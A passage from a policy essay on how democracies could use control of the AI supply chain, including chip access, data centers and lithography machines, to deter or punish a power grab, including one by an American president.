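Each government would need to be more than 92 percent sure that the others would act. These figures are invented, and a government that cared more about American democracy would act with less certainty. But the example shows why governments that would all gain from acting together might still do nothing. The president could also undermine the plan by offering one of them, perhaps Japan, an exemption from his tariffs. Casteels notes that the US government already prefers to deal with European governments one at a time.

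A standing coalition could make governments more confident in one another. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues proposed that the United States lead a "loose network" of democracies that together dominate the AI supply chain. The network would have no formal organization, and members would not have to agree on every question. They would approve one another's investments faster, share safety research and reduce their dependence on China for minerals. Governments could also give members better access to advanced chips. The Biden administration planned something similar in January 2025 with a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, but the Trump administration withdrew it before its main requirements took effect.

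Giving democracies better access would create a penalty that existing chip controls lack. A country whose prime minister cancelled an election could lose its place in the top tier, and with it years of investment in data centers. The penalty would deter him only if members said in advance what counts as a power grab and who decides. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues designed their coalition mainly to compete with authoritarian states, and they also want to work with the Gulf monarchies without relying on them too much. Any member with enough gas and money would probably be treated as Qatar was after its 1995 coup.

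The American government has begun building a similar group called Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea joined before the Netherlands, which joined in June 2026 during the visit on which Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act. He warned then that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable, according to van Gerven. Pax Silica's members include most of the governments that could cut off an American ruler, but the United States convened the group, and its purpose is to secure supplies.

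### A power grab in the leading country

A coalition led by the United States could restrain its smaller members much more effectively than it could restrain the United States. A president who seized power would take over the export-control agency, the list of favored countries and the authority behind the Anthropic order. He could then threaten to cut off allies' chips and models unless they recognized his government. The cutoff would take effect within a day, while if the allies stopped sending lithography machines, it might take years to hurt him.

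Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that allies have understandable doubts about American reliability, and that AI could concentrate power in ways that weaken democratic accountability. They still consider American technology and money indispensable. They may be right about who can build data centers, but allies would find it hardest to punish a partner they can't do without.

Their proposal to spread data centers across Canada, northern Europe, Australia and other friendly places could help. They suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's computing power could do real damage by taking it offline. If American companies came to depend on machines in Norway or Canada, those governments would have a threat that worked as fast as Washington's. The effect would be small at first, because most of the machines are in the United States and American companies own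 many of the others.

Allies could also organize without the United States. Gehrke proposed a steering group on economic deterrence that would include the Netherlands, Germany and France, with Britain as an associate. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries pool their computing capacity, run downloadable models on their own machines and negotiate guarantees of access. These measures would not directly threaten an American ruler, but governments that could survive an American cut-off would be freer to impose their own.

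Another proposal would weaken the suppliers' hold on everyone. Siddharth Yadav and Khush Advani of ORF Middle East suggest that Japan, South Korea, India and the UAE build a rival to ASML's EUV machine, using Japanese materials, Korean factories, Indian engineers and Emirati money. A working rival would protect those countries from American and Dutch pressure, but a future ruler whom ASML had cut off could buy from the new group, which would be partly financed by an absolute monarchy.

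Woodward and Rogoyski compare the position of America's allies to their old dependence on GPS. The United States could deny the signal in a crisis, so despite decades of alliance, the Europeans agreed in 2002 to fund their own system, Galileo, which began service in 2016.
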